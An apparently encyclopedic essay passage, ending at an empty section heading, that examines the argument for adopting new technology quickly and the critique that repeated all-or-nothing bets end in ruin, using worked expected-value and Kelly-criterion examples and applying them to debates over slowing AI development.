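# The argument for adopting new technology faster, and the dispute over its expected-value reasoning

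## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

Advocates of adopting new technology faster argue from history. They claim that most new technologies have done more good than harm, and that most of the people who fought them were mistaken. They conclude that a society should adopt each new technology quickly and accept occasional failures for the sake of the long-run gains. Critics seldom deny that technology has been beneficial so far. They object that a single failure of a certain kind could end the gains permanently, and that a policy can have an excellent average outcome and still end in disaster almost every time anyone follows it.

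In early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, two bloggers applied the argument to artificial intelligence. One was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was spending a year at OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, working on the theory of AI safety (Filan 2023). In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson cited the campaign against nuclear power as a warning to anyone sure that a frightening technology must be stopped. Scott Alexander replied in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that one can like technology's odds and still refuse to stake everything on a single bet. But Alexander also wrote that, read carefully, the two did not disagree, and Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, supported going ahead with AI research "with extreme caution". Aaronson gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central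 causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play such a role in saving humanity.

By the end of 2026, the same question affected training schedules and draft laws. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining a new model (the first large stage of building one) by at least six weeks. He also asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train the next ones. Whether six weeks is too long or much too short depends on how one weighs the lost benefits against the reduced risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. President Trump had already rejected any slowdown in September, but Garekar (2026),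 in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces his refusal to the rivalry with China, a separate reason for haste that would apply even if past technologies had turned out badly.

### The steps

The argument seldom appears whole. Assembled from its usual parts, it goes like this:

1. Past technologies were mostly worth having, even after one subtracts the harm they did.
2. Their opponents were confident and mostly wrong.
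3. Delay forgoes benefits, and those benefits compound.
4. So the next technology has positive expected value: averaged over the ways it might turn out, it does more good than harm.
5. So society should adopt it fast, and then do the same with its successors.
6. So over many adoptions the gains swamp the losses.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave steps 2 and 3 their most heated form in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. It opens with "We are being lied to". Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*, reports that the supposed lies include warnings that technology takes jobs, lowers wages and increases inequality. 404 Media highlighted a line that calls impeding AI "a form of murder". Andreessen takes step 3 to its extreme here, reasoning that if a technology would save lives, people die when it arrives late, and whoever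 caused the delay is responsible. He also lists "existential risk" and the Precautionary Principle among the names for a sixty-year campaign against technology, so he treats the critics' main worry as a symptom of the error in step 2. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, discussed the essay on their firm's podcast, and the firm reposted the episode in January 2026.

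Step 3 also has a more moderate version. Suppose welfare grows by 2 percent a year and something delays that growth by ten years. At every later date, people are then about 18 percent worse off than they would have been, and the absolute gap keeps widening. People who want to slow down also take this argument seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower AI development and mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

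Critics usually grant the first three steps, at least as rough generalisations. Alexander does so with some enthusiasm, calling science and technology "great bets". He agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power and adds two cases, the boards that vet research on human subjects and the reviews that hold up new housing. In both, he thinks precaution has done far more harm than it prevented. Some business leaders who now ask for limits on AI also favour technological progress. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves people more.

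Step 4 is more disputed because it depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. A new vaccine belongs to the classes of vaccines, medicines and inventions in general, which have different track records. In Alexander's deliberately absurd example, Osama bin Laden opens a laboratory to build a supervirus. He could truthfully say that obstructing science out of exaggerated fear has killed more people than science has, but nobody would have to let him continue. A project should not be credited with a good record just because it belongs to a broad class that has one. Alexander concedes that opponents of nearly every technology have had some story about why theirs was the exception, so he does not rest his case on this objection.

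He and most other critics focus on step 6. Gains can far outweigh losses over many adoptions only if the adoptions continue. Step 6 therefore needs a premise that the list leaves out, which is that every loss, however bad, leaves a society able to try the next thing. A loss that stops the series does its own damage and also cancels every gain that would have come later. For this reason, someone can accept steps 1 to 4, including the claim that the next technology has positive expected value, and still doubt step 6.

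### The terms

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a technology has a 90 percent chance of raising welfare by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 10 percent, its expected value is a gain of 8 percent (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). Adopting it will either raise welfare by 10 percent or lower it by 10 percent. The 8 percent is the average gain across a large number of such technologies, if their results could be pooled.

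Ruin is a loss that makes further bets impossible, so later gains cannot repair it. A gambler who loses nine tenths of his money can still bet, so a large loss is not necessarily ruin, but even a small loss is ruin if it takes all he has. Alexander lists leaded petrol, thalidomide for morning sickness and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer among the technologies that went badly, but he says society mostly recovered from them. By this definition, they were losses, some of them terrible, but not ruin.

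An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive but can never again shape what happens to them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president Greg Brockman, seems to place the loss of human control over the future in this class. The two would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than lose that control by building it. They do not say what probability of losing control they would accept in order to build it. Aaronson, considering a different benefit, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He says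 his own might be as high as 0.02.

The last two terms deal with risk that accumulates. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate summed over time, and if the sum is H, the probability that catastrophe strikes at some point in the period is

1 − e^(−H),

where e is the constant 2.718. A hazard rate of 1 percent a year for a century gives H = 1 and a probability of 63 percent. The answer falls short of 100 percent because a world that has already ended cannot end a second time. A rate of 0.1 percent a year, kept up for a thousand years, also gives H = 1 and the same 63 percent.

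The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether the rate ever falls. If it starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a tenth every year, the yearly rates never add up to more than 0.1, and the total risk for all time stays below 10 percent. A steady rate of 0.1 percent is far more dangerous over the long run, even though it starts ten times lower, because its sum grows without limit.

### Two series of adoptions

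A numerical example using these terms shows the gap in step 6. Two imaginary civilisations each adopt a hundred technologies, one after another. The figures are invented and don't describe any real technology.

In series A, each technology adds 10 percent to welfare with probability 0.9 and removes 10 percent with probability 0.1. On average, each technology multiplies welfare by 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.08. A typical run of 100 technologies has 90 successes and 10 failures, which multiplies welfare by 1.1^90 × 0.9^10, or about 1,850.

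In series B, each technology adds 10 percent with probability 0.99 and ends everything with probability 0.01. The average factor is 0.99 × 1.1 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.089, so B is the better series by this measure. But the chance of getting through all hundred rounds is 0.99^100, or 36.6 percent.

| After 100 rounds | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Average factor per round | 1.08 | 1.089 |
| Average final welfare, as a multiple of the start | about 2,200 | about 5,040 |
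| Median final welfare (half of runs do better, half worse) | about 1,850 | 0 |
| Share of runs that survive | 100 percent | 36.6 percent |

Step 6 is correct for a world like A, where the average and the median lead to much the same conclusion. A run with twenty failures instead of ten, which happens about once in five hundred tries, still multiplies welfare by roughly 250. It would take 48 failures in a hundred to leave people worse off than when they began. Even a freak disaster that destroyed nine tenths of all welfare would set the typical run back by only about 31 rounds.

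Series B's average, unlike A's, comes entirely from the 36.6 percent of runs that survive. Each of those ends with about 13,780 times its original welfare and the rest end with nothing, so the average is about 5,040 times the original, although no run ever ends at that figure. The average over all runs keeps growing by 8.9 percent a round even as fewer runs survive. After 69 rounds a run is more likely than not to have ended, and after 500 rounds fewer than one in a hundred is still going. The inhabitants of any surviving run have seen only successes, a better record than anyone in series A is likely to have.

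The average favours B, which is the wrong ranking for anybody who cares about still being there at the end. This does not prove that choosing B is a mistake. A person who holds that one should always maximise expected value will choose B, and there are serious arguments for that position. But the case for B depends on those arguments, and Steps 1 to 5 cannot supply them, because the steps would be the same in either world.

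The comparison depends heavily on the 1 percent risk in series B. If the risk were one in a million, 99.99 percent of runs would survive the hundred rounds, and B would be better than A for most purposes. A reader commenting on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten raised this objection about the real case. The reader thought that opposing AI research makes sense at even odds of disaster, but makes little sense if the odds are one in a million and nuclear war has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation within the century anyway.

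Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, raises a different objection to such models. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, so AI development is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The objection is fair, and the example can be changed to reflect it. Suppose a more careful civilisation gains only 8 percent from each technology, because care takes time and money, but cuts the chance of ruin from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. It survives the hundred rounds in 90.5 percent of runs and ends those runs about 2,200 times better off. Its average factor per round is 1.079, the lowest of the three.

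## The case for adopting new technology faster

People who argue for speed mostly think they live in a world like series A, where a bad technology does limited damage and the next good one more than makes up for it. Some have argued this for decades. The philosopher Max More, a leader of the "extropian" movement, which wanted technology to lift the limits on human life, drafted a rule for judging new technologies in 2004 and 2005. The policy analyst Adam Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014, and the economist Tyler Cowen made a moral case for economic growth in *Stubborn Attachments* in 2018. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several of his peers asked what it was. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a supporter recognised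 ideas the extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists. Andreessen published his two essays in 2023 and put Jezos first on the list of "patron saints" at the end of the second.

These writers make four arguments, which concern the opponents of past technologies, the benefits lost through delay, the compounding of growth, and the ability of new technology to repair harm done by old technology. They often treat the four as one argument, but the four need different premises, and some fail if a loss can be permanent.

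### The opponents who were wrong

Aaronson's example is the movement against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Its members had serious things to fear, including weapons proliferation, radioactive waste and meltdowns like the ones at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Aaronson has never read of one who felt any doubt. When nuclear executives said that a reactor was different from a bomb, the activists could shrug, since executives would say that whether or not it was true. In his telling, the activists then drove up the cost of nuclear power on the principle that if it was cheap enough to compete, it could not yet be safe enough. Countries burned more fossil fuel instead and the climate suffered. Aaronson concludes that the activists' certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be". (Researchers have since tried to measure the damage.)

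Aaronson then adds a twist, which Alexander left out when he quoted the passage at length. Perhaps, Aaronson says, the warming from fossil fuels will turn out to be the only thing holding off another ice age, in which case the activists saved civilisation after all. He doesn't mean this seriously, but uses it to explain why he refuses to endorse anybody's detailed scenario for AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction. His warning against confidence in such predictions is a weaker claim than that opponents of technology are usually wrong. It is easier to defend, but it applies equally to confident advocates.

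A reader commenting on Aaronson's post added that many activists of the time must have expected oil and gas to run out soon anyway. If so, much of their error was in forecasting what people would use instead of uranium, which turned out to be coal. The decision whether to block a technology always depends on a forecast of the alternative.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks that Aaronson was mainly answering people who would ban chatbots for spreading misinformation or upsetting their users. That reading fits the rest of Aaronson's post. By February 2023 a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and Aaronson knew of no deaths. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the concrete harm reached perhaps 0.001 percent of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that if experts called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would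 stop listening before the dangerous failures came. A threshold like his works well for harms that build up visibly, since there is time to react as the count rises, but it gives no protection against a harm that arrives all at once. Aaronson does not apply it to everything. He accepts the 1960s decision to keep nuclear explosives out of civilian use, although engineers might have used them to move rivers or deflect asteroids. Weeks later, during the debate over a six-month pause on larger AI models, Aaronson (2023) admitted in *Quips are what I've got*, a post he half offered as an April Fools' joke, that he had no belief system for deciding such a question.

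In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in 2023, Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a "moral panic". His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. His strongest example is the fear of job losses. People have predicted mass unemployment since the mechanical loom, including over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. Yet by late 2019, he says, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He answers the objection that AI is different by saying that people made the same claim every time.

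He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. These concessions weaken his argument more than he admits. A collection of alarms that came to nothing cannot show how often alarms come to nothing, because it leaves out the justified ones. Even a complete collection would only describe the kinds of harm that people have already experienced.

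### The cost of delay that nobody counts

When a drug kills people, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. People also die when a useful drug arrives two years late, but hardly anyone can tell which of them it would have saved. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and two more years of trials would detect a side effect that has a 10 percent chance of existing and would kill 50,000 people if it did. Waiting for the trials would lead to 20,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented, and would avoid 5,000 deaths from the side effect on average. Approving the drug at once is therefore the better choice, but it gives the regulator a 10 percent chance of having to explain 50,000 visible deaths, while a regulator who waits will probably never have to explain anything.

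Economists call the forgone benefit an opportunity cost. A contributor to Econlib (2007) saw this idea as the basis of all of More's work, and gave unseen progress the same weight as visible losses. More turned the idea into a procedure in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He asks decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, to treat natural dangers on the same basis as man-made ones, and to place the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. His November revision (More, 2005) adds that people should be able to make their own trade-offs wherever feasible.

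He was arguing against the precautionary principle, a family of rules for taking precautions before the science is settled. One well-known version, the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. More complains that people who apply such rules imagine the worst outcome of going ahead and no bad outcome of holding back. He gives the example of campaigners who opposed pesticides because traces of them might cause cancer. More thinks they never considered that restricting pesticides would probably raise cancer rates, presumably because fruit and vegetables would cost more and people would eat less of them. Kevin Kelly, in his blog The Technium, similarly warns that when conditions change fast, keeping things as they are does harm that may not show up for years.

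More's attack works best against the strong versions of the precautionary principle. As he acknowledges, some versions apply only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 refers to "cost-effective measures". He still rejects them all, but a rule limited in this way would not restrict most inventions. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, does not distinguish between versions. He writes that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the taming of fire, and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. More instead traces it to a German rule, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and then to conferences on the North Sea from 1984 onwards.

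Thierer's permissionless innovation turns the same concern into a legal default. Inventors would not have to ask permission before trying something. Courts, insurers and consumers would deal with harms as they appear, and the state would step in earlier only if somebody made a compelling case that serious harm was coming. Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at Warwick, goes further than either man. In an interview for the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he says people do better to embrace risk as an opportunity than to fear it.

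The point about uncounted victims is sound, however technologies usually turn out. But caution also saves people who are never counted. Someone saved from a faulty aircraft by a safety rule doesn't know it, just as someone who died waiting for a drug didn't know that a faster approval would have saved them. If the hypothetical side effect above had a 50 percent chance of existing, the extra trials would save 25,000 lives on average while 20,000 people died because of the delay, so the regulator should wait. Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born, and those victims would be the hardest to notice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that lives are lost through delay, takes both kinds of loss seriously. Andreessen considers only the losses from delay when he calls slowing AI a form of murder.

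### Growth that compounds

Cowen's argument concerns the whole economy over very long periods. He points out that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Over 120 years, a difference of one point a year compounds to a factor of about 3.3. Cowen also thinks that people should give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, so for him the growth rate matters more than almost any benefit that a policy could deliver today.

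The effect of slowing down depends on whether growth is delayed once or slowed permanently. The ten-year delay in the earlier example leaves people 18 percent worse off, and that percentage never grows. If a society becomes permanently more cautious and grows at 1.5 percent a year instead of 2, its people are 39 percent worse off after a century and 63 percent worse off after two, and the shortfall keeps growing. A six-month pause on one technology is a one-time delay. Cowen's argument applies most strongly to habits and institutions that slow everything down permanently. Advocates of speed sometimes treat a pause as a permanent cut in the growth rate. They might be right if a pause sets a precedent, but they need to argue for that claim separately.

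Andreessen argues by elimination that technology is the only source of growth that can last. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. If that is roughly correct, blocking an invention mostly hurts the public, and inventors left to themselves will invent too little. But by the same reasoning, a company that would suffer only a small part of the damage from a disaster has too little reason to prevent one.

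Cowen is more careful than many who borrow from him. He wants societies to maximise the *sustainable* rate of growth, which rules out a boom that ends in collapse, and his broad measure of wealth includes leisure and the environment. He asks how to make civilisation more stable as well as how to raise growth. In March 2023 he nevertheless argued on his blog for going ahead with AI. He reasoned that nobody can predict the long-run results of a radical technology, so extinction is one remote possibility among many. A reader can accept his theory of growth without accepting this judgement about AI.

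### Harm that later technology repairs

Many pessimists would grant that growth has been good but still expect its side effects to eventually outweigh the benefits. Advocates answer that technology solves the problems it creates faster than they accumulate. Andreessen says there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation and vaccines for pandemics. Most of these problems are much older than industry. To support the claim that technology solves the problems it creates, he would need cases in which one technology repaired the damage done by another.

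New technology has sometimes fixed problems caused by older technology. Chemists developed substitutes for the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, and refiners found ways to make petrol without lead. But governments also banned or phased out the harmful products, which made the replacements spread much faster. This kind of repair requires people who notice the damage, officials with the power to act on it, and enough time. Andreessen's remark that Americans emit less carbon per head than a century ago is closer to the evidence he needs, though it covers only one country's emissions and not the carbon already in the air.

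James Pethokoukis better explains why repair might work. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, he draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that anyone who must know the outcome before acting can never act. Since nobody can foresee every danger, a society should build up its ability to handle surprises. Rich countries with advanced technology have more money, skills and options when something goes wrong, provided, Pethokoukis adds, that they also have adequate government.

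E/acc has the most ambitious version of this argument. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and dissipate it. On their view, life is one result of this tendency, and intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, since it moves resources towards the organisations that use them well.

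Their case against central control follows from this picture, although it would also hold without the physics. They argue that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top affects everything below. They conclude that it is better to let many people try many things. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, a population's average fitness improves at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. In a market, this means that if a hundred firms try a hundred uses for an invention, the bad ideas fail, other firms copy the good ones, and the average improves. A regulator who forces all hundred to do the same thing removes the variation and stops the improvement.

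This argument is persuasive when applied to firms, and many economists believe something close to it. But selection raises the average by eliminating failures, so it needs a population in which some members fail and others carry on. Humanity has only one civilisation of global reach. Jezos and bayeslord are attracted to the idea of an "archipelago" of small states with different rules competing for members. That would provide a population for selection to work on, but only for mistakes whose effects stay within one state, and an engineered pandemic would spread to others.

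### Whether the danger is real, and whether it is worth taking

The advocates disagree sharply about existential catastrophe. Andreessen calls the idea that AI could decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In the a16z essay, he says that a machine is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He also calls the fear unscientific because nobody has told him what would falsify it.

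This argument rebuts a claim that most critics don't make. A chess program isn't alive and wants nothing, but it still takes pieces that its opponent wants to keep. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander worries that a faulty system will appear to work, and that people will install millions of copies before anyone discovers the fault. Such a system could be dangerous without an evolved will to survive. Andreessen's question about falsification is fair, but he names no test for his own assurance either. He also predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster.

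Andreessen himself accepts one danger, which is that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. His list of AI-assisted crimes includes making a bioweapon. He says a ban would require a world government that watched every computer, which would leave no free society to protect. (Aaronson makes a milder form of this point, with the War on Drugs as his example of what it takes to suppress something people want.) Andreessen would rely on existing criminal law and on using AI to defend against computer attacks and disease. The proposal is sensible as far as it goes, but he gives no reason to expect AI to help defenders more than attackers, which matters a great deal for biological weapons.

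Other advocates acknowledge the risk and would take it. Pethokoukis discusses extinction and permanent tyranny as real possibilities but concludes that slowing down may be the biggest risk of all. Jezos and bayeslord take a third position, declaring no particular allegiance to biological life and expecting intelligence to move into other materials in order to spread to the stars. They are also confident that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. For someone who believes this, the replacement of human beings by conscious machines might be the next in the series of gains and would not end it.

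Few people share that view, and the physics is no reason to adopt it. Even if physical laws favour whatever captures the most energy, it doesn't follow that anyone should promote it. A reader replied to the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The doctor is right about the chemistry, but most people would reject the decision.

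### Speed as government policy

American politicians have taken up parts of this case. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He allowed that safety mattered but thought it was the wrong focus. He combined the argument against delay with the argument about jobs, promising that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

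*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, recommends removing regulations that hold back AI and granting faster permits for data centres and power supply. But it also recommends that government experts test the most advanced models for national-security risks, and calls for more research into how AI systems work internally. It therefore departs from a strict reading of permissionless innovation, which would suggest fixing all problems only after they occur.

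Rivalry with China is another reason given for haste, and it has little to do with past inventions. Trump refused to slow AI down in September 2026 largely for this reason, if Garekar is right about the role of China. Andreessen had made the same argument three years earlier in the a16z essay, where he calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and recommends the strategy that he credits Ronald Reagan with using to win the Cold War. The argument depends on relative speed, so if America and China both go faster, neither gains on the other, and both take whatever risks come with haste. It therefore also gives each side a reason to prefer an agreed slowdown to a race, provided that each could check on the other. The arguments from the historical record, growth and the harm done by delay give no such reason, because they imply that a slowdown everybody joins is the worst kind.

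### Which arguments survive a permanent loss

For a single decision, at least, the argument about uncounted harms requires only that faster adoption have positive expected value. The calculation puts lives lost to delay, lives lost to accidents, and extinction on the same scale, each weighted by its probability, with extinction counted as a very large loss. The method doesn't require that people be able to recover from a bad outcome, but someone must estimate the probability of extinction and include it even when the estimate is small and uncertain.

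The growth argument can also be run on expected value alone, but it can then justify a large risk of extinction. Suppose that haste would avoid the same ten-year delay, with its lasting loss of 18 percent, but carry a one-off probability r of extinction. Someone who values welfare in proportion to its size, and counts an extinct world as zero, would compare 1 − r with 0.82 over the long run and choose haste whenever r is less than 18 percent. Hardly anyone would accept odds like that in order to be richer sooner. A society that accepted an 18 percent risk ten times in a row would have a 14 percent chance of survival, although its expected welfare would be no lower than if it had waited each time. The 18 percent threshold assumes that an extra unit of welfare is worth as much to the rich as to the poor, and it would be much lower without that assumption.

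The argument from repair depends on losses being recoverable, and so does most of the argument from past opponents. Those opponents were wrong about technologies whose failures people survived and corrected, so their mistakes are weak evidence about a failure that nobody could correct. Aaronson's modest lesson, that frightened and confident people can be badly mistaken, holds whether or not the losses are recoverable.

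In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More tells decision-makers to discount a technology's harms according to how feasible it is to adapt to them. Extinction gets no discount, because nobody can adapt to it. He also gives irreversible effects priority over passing ones, but he ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones. A speculative, distant and irreversible catastrophe therefore ranks high by one of his tests and low by the others, and he doesn't say how to weigh the tests against each other. Adam Thierer's position has a similar problem. He would allow precaution against catastrophic, irreversible harm, but he also wants the harm to be tangible and immediate, and with some technologies it may be too late to act by then.

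One strong reply from the advocates is that standing still is dangerous too. More insists that the risks of stagnation are at least as real as those of progress. Alexander himself finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else a century or two later. Pethokoukis mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", a global tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. This would be ruin by the definition used for series B, and it might come about because the wrong government got to advanced AI first. If refusing a technology also carries a yearly chance of ruin, both policies repeatedly risk ruin, and the right comparison is between their cumulative risks. Pethokoukis relies on an economic model in which faster progress often lowers the total risk.

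## The objection that repeated all-or-nothing bets end in ruin

In a March 2023 essay replying to the case for speed, Scott Alexander imagines a gambler at a casino who has 1,000 dollars and may bet once a day on a coin toss. A right guess doubles his stake and a wrong guess loses it. He is slightly psychic and guesses right 75 percent of the time, so every dollar he stakes becomes 1.50 dollars on average. He has to decide how much to stake each day.

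The gambler gets the highest average return by staking everything each day. After five days he would have an average of 1,000 × 1.5^5, or about 7,594 dollars, compared with 1,002.50 if he staked one dollar a day. (Alexander, who warns that he is bad at maths, gives 7,500 and 1,008, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) But a gambler who stakes everything has money left after the fifth bet only if he guesses right all five times, which has a probability of 0.75^5, or 23.7 percent. He then has 32,000 dollars, and the other 76.3 percent of the time he has nothing.

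After 50 days his average wealth is about 638 billion dollars, but he has only a one in 1.8 million chance of having any money. If he does have any, he has more than a quintillion dollars, which is more money than exists. Series B in the first section works the same way.

### How much a gambler should stake

The standard answer to the gambler's problem came out of research on communication lines. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, J. L. Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet on the games. If the results are always accurate, he should stake everything on each bet. If they are sometimes garbled, staking everything still leaves him with the most money on average, but Kelly wrote that this "would be little comfort", since after many bets the gambler would probably be broke. Kelly therefore asked what fixed share of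 his money the gambler should stake.

Call the share f and the probability of winning p. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, in any order, he has

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

times what he started with. Over a long series, the share of wins comes close to p and the share of losses to 1 − p. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the growth per bet settles at

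G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

G is highest where a slightly larger stake adds as much through the wins as it takes away through the losses:

p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1.

For Alexander's gambler, f = 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so he should stake half his money each time. His wealth then typically grows by about 14 percent per bet (1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 1.14). For a fair coin, f is zero, so he should not bet.

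Other stakes do worse over the long run, and some do much worse. In 40 bets, the middle outcome is 30 wins and 10 losses, which gives these results:

| Share staked each time | Average growth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Median after 40 bets, from 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 12.5 percent | 10.0 percent | 45,500 dollars |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 14.0 percent | 187,000 dollars |
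| 75 percent | 37.5 percent | 7.6 percent | 18,600 dollars |
| 90 percent | 45 percent | −9.0 percent | 23 dollars |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | −100 percent | 0 dollars |

The average result keeps rising as the gambler stakes a larger share of his money, but the typical result is highest when he stakes half and falls beyond that. Above about 84 percent, the typical gambler loses money over time even though every bet is in his favour, so holding a little back is not enough to make a good bet safe to repeat.

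Kelly proved that in a game with no end, a gambler who uses this share will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed share, and will stay ahead. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. (Whether this makes the Kelly rule just one of many ways to value money is part of the dispute over expected value.) He also described a gambler who should ignore the rule because his wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, since losing it does not shrink the next week's stake.

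### From the casino to civilisation

Alexander thinks most technologies are like bets with modest stakes. He calls gain-of-function research on coronaviruses (experiments that give a virus new abilities in order to study it) a big loss. Pursuing nuclear power at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls, he says, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil fuel pollution. A society that loses such a bet loses only part of what it has and can bet again. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, and Alexander's rule is never to do that, however good the odds.

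He illustrates the difference with two imaginary worlds. In the first, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly. A few people probably die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the second, people try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, and any failure kills everyone. Their chance of survival is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024.

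The chance that all ten technologies fail in the first world is also 1 in 1,024. People there will almost certainly get something good out of the ten attempts because they can drop the failures and keep the successes, whereas people in the second world need all ten to succeed.

Several of Alexander's readers complained, correctly, that he had assumed the even odds, so the figure of 1 in 1,024 is not evidence about AI. If each of the ten technologies carried the 2 percent risk that Aaronson gives for AI, the world would have an 82 percent chance of surviving all ten. At much lower risks the danger nearly disappears, as in series B.

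Alexander's figure also assumes that each technology's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose instead that "even odds" means that nobody knows whether people can control advanced AI systems. If they can, all ten technologies go well, and if they cannot, the first one is fatal. The chance of surviving all ten is then one in two, the same as the chance of surviving one. A one-in-two chance of extinction is still appalling, but repetition does not increase it. Real cases probably lie between this one and full independence.

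The analogy is weakest at the step from a full stake to a smaller one. Kelly thought that his theory might apply to economic situations other than gambling, provided that people can reinvest their profits and can vary the amount they stake. Societies do reinvest what they gain from technology. But nobody can expose half of humanity to a technology that would kill everyone, so the gambler's remedy of staking less is not available. (Some of Alexander's readers replied that AI is really many small bets, a question for the section on reversible steps.)

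If the only choices are to stake everything or nothing, the better choice under the Kelly formula is nothing, unless a win is certain. At f = 1 the formula's second term is (1 − p) log 0, which is minus infinity whenever p is less than 1. This is true even with a bigger prize. If partial stakes are allowed and a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the best share is p − (1 − p)/b, which stays below p no matter how large b is. Somebody who is 75 percent sure of winning unlimited abundance should still stake no more than 75 percent of what he has.

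Alexander doesn't accept this result himself. He supposes that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001 percent chance, or one in 100 billion, of creating a pathogen that would kill everybody, and he doesn't think anyone should have refused it for that reason. A gambler with those odds at even money should hold back two millionths of a cent of his 1,000 dollars. The inventor of vaccination could not hold back anything, so vaccination scores minus infinity under the formula, the same as AI at even odds. Alexander must therefore be relying on something other than the Kelly rule, presumably a threshold below which a chance of total loss is too small to matter. That is sensible, and most people treat small risks this way. But he never says where the threshold lies, and whether to go ahead with AI depends on that as well as on the odds.

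### Precaution for ruin only

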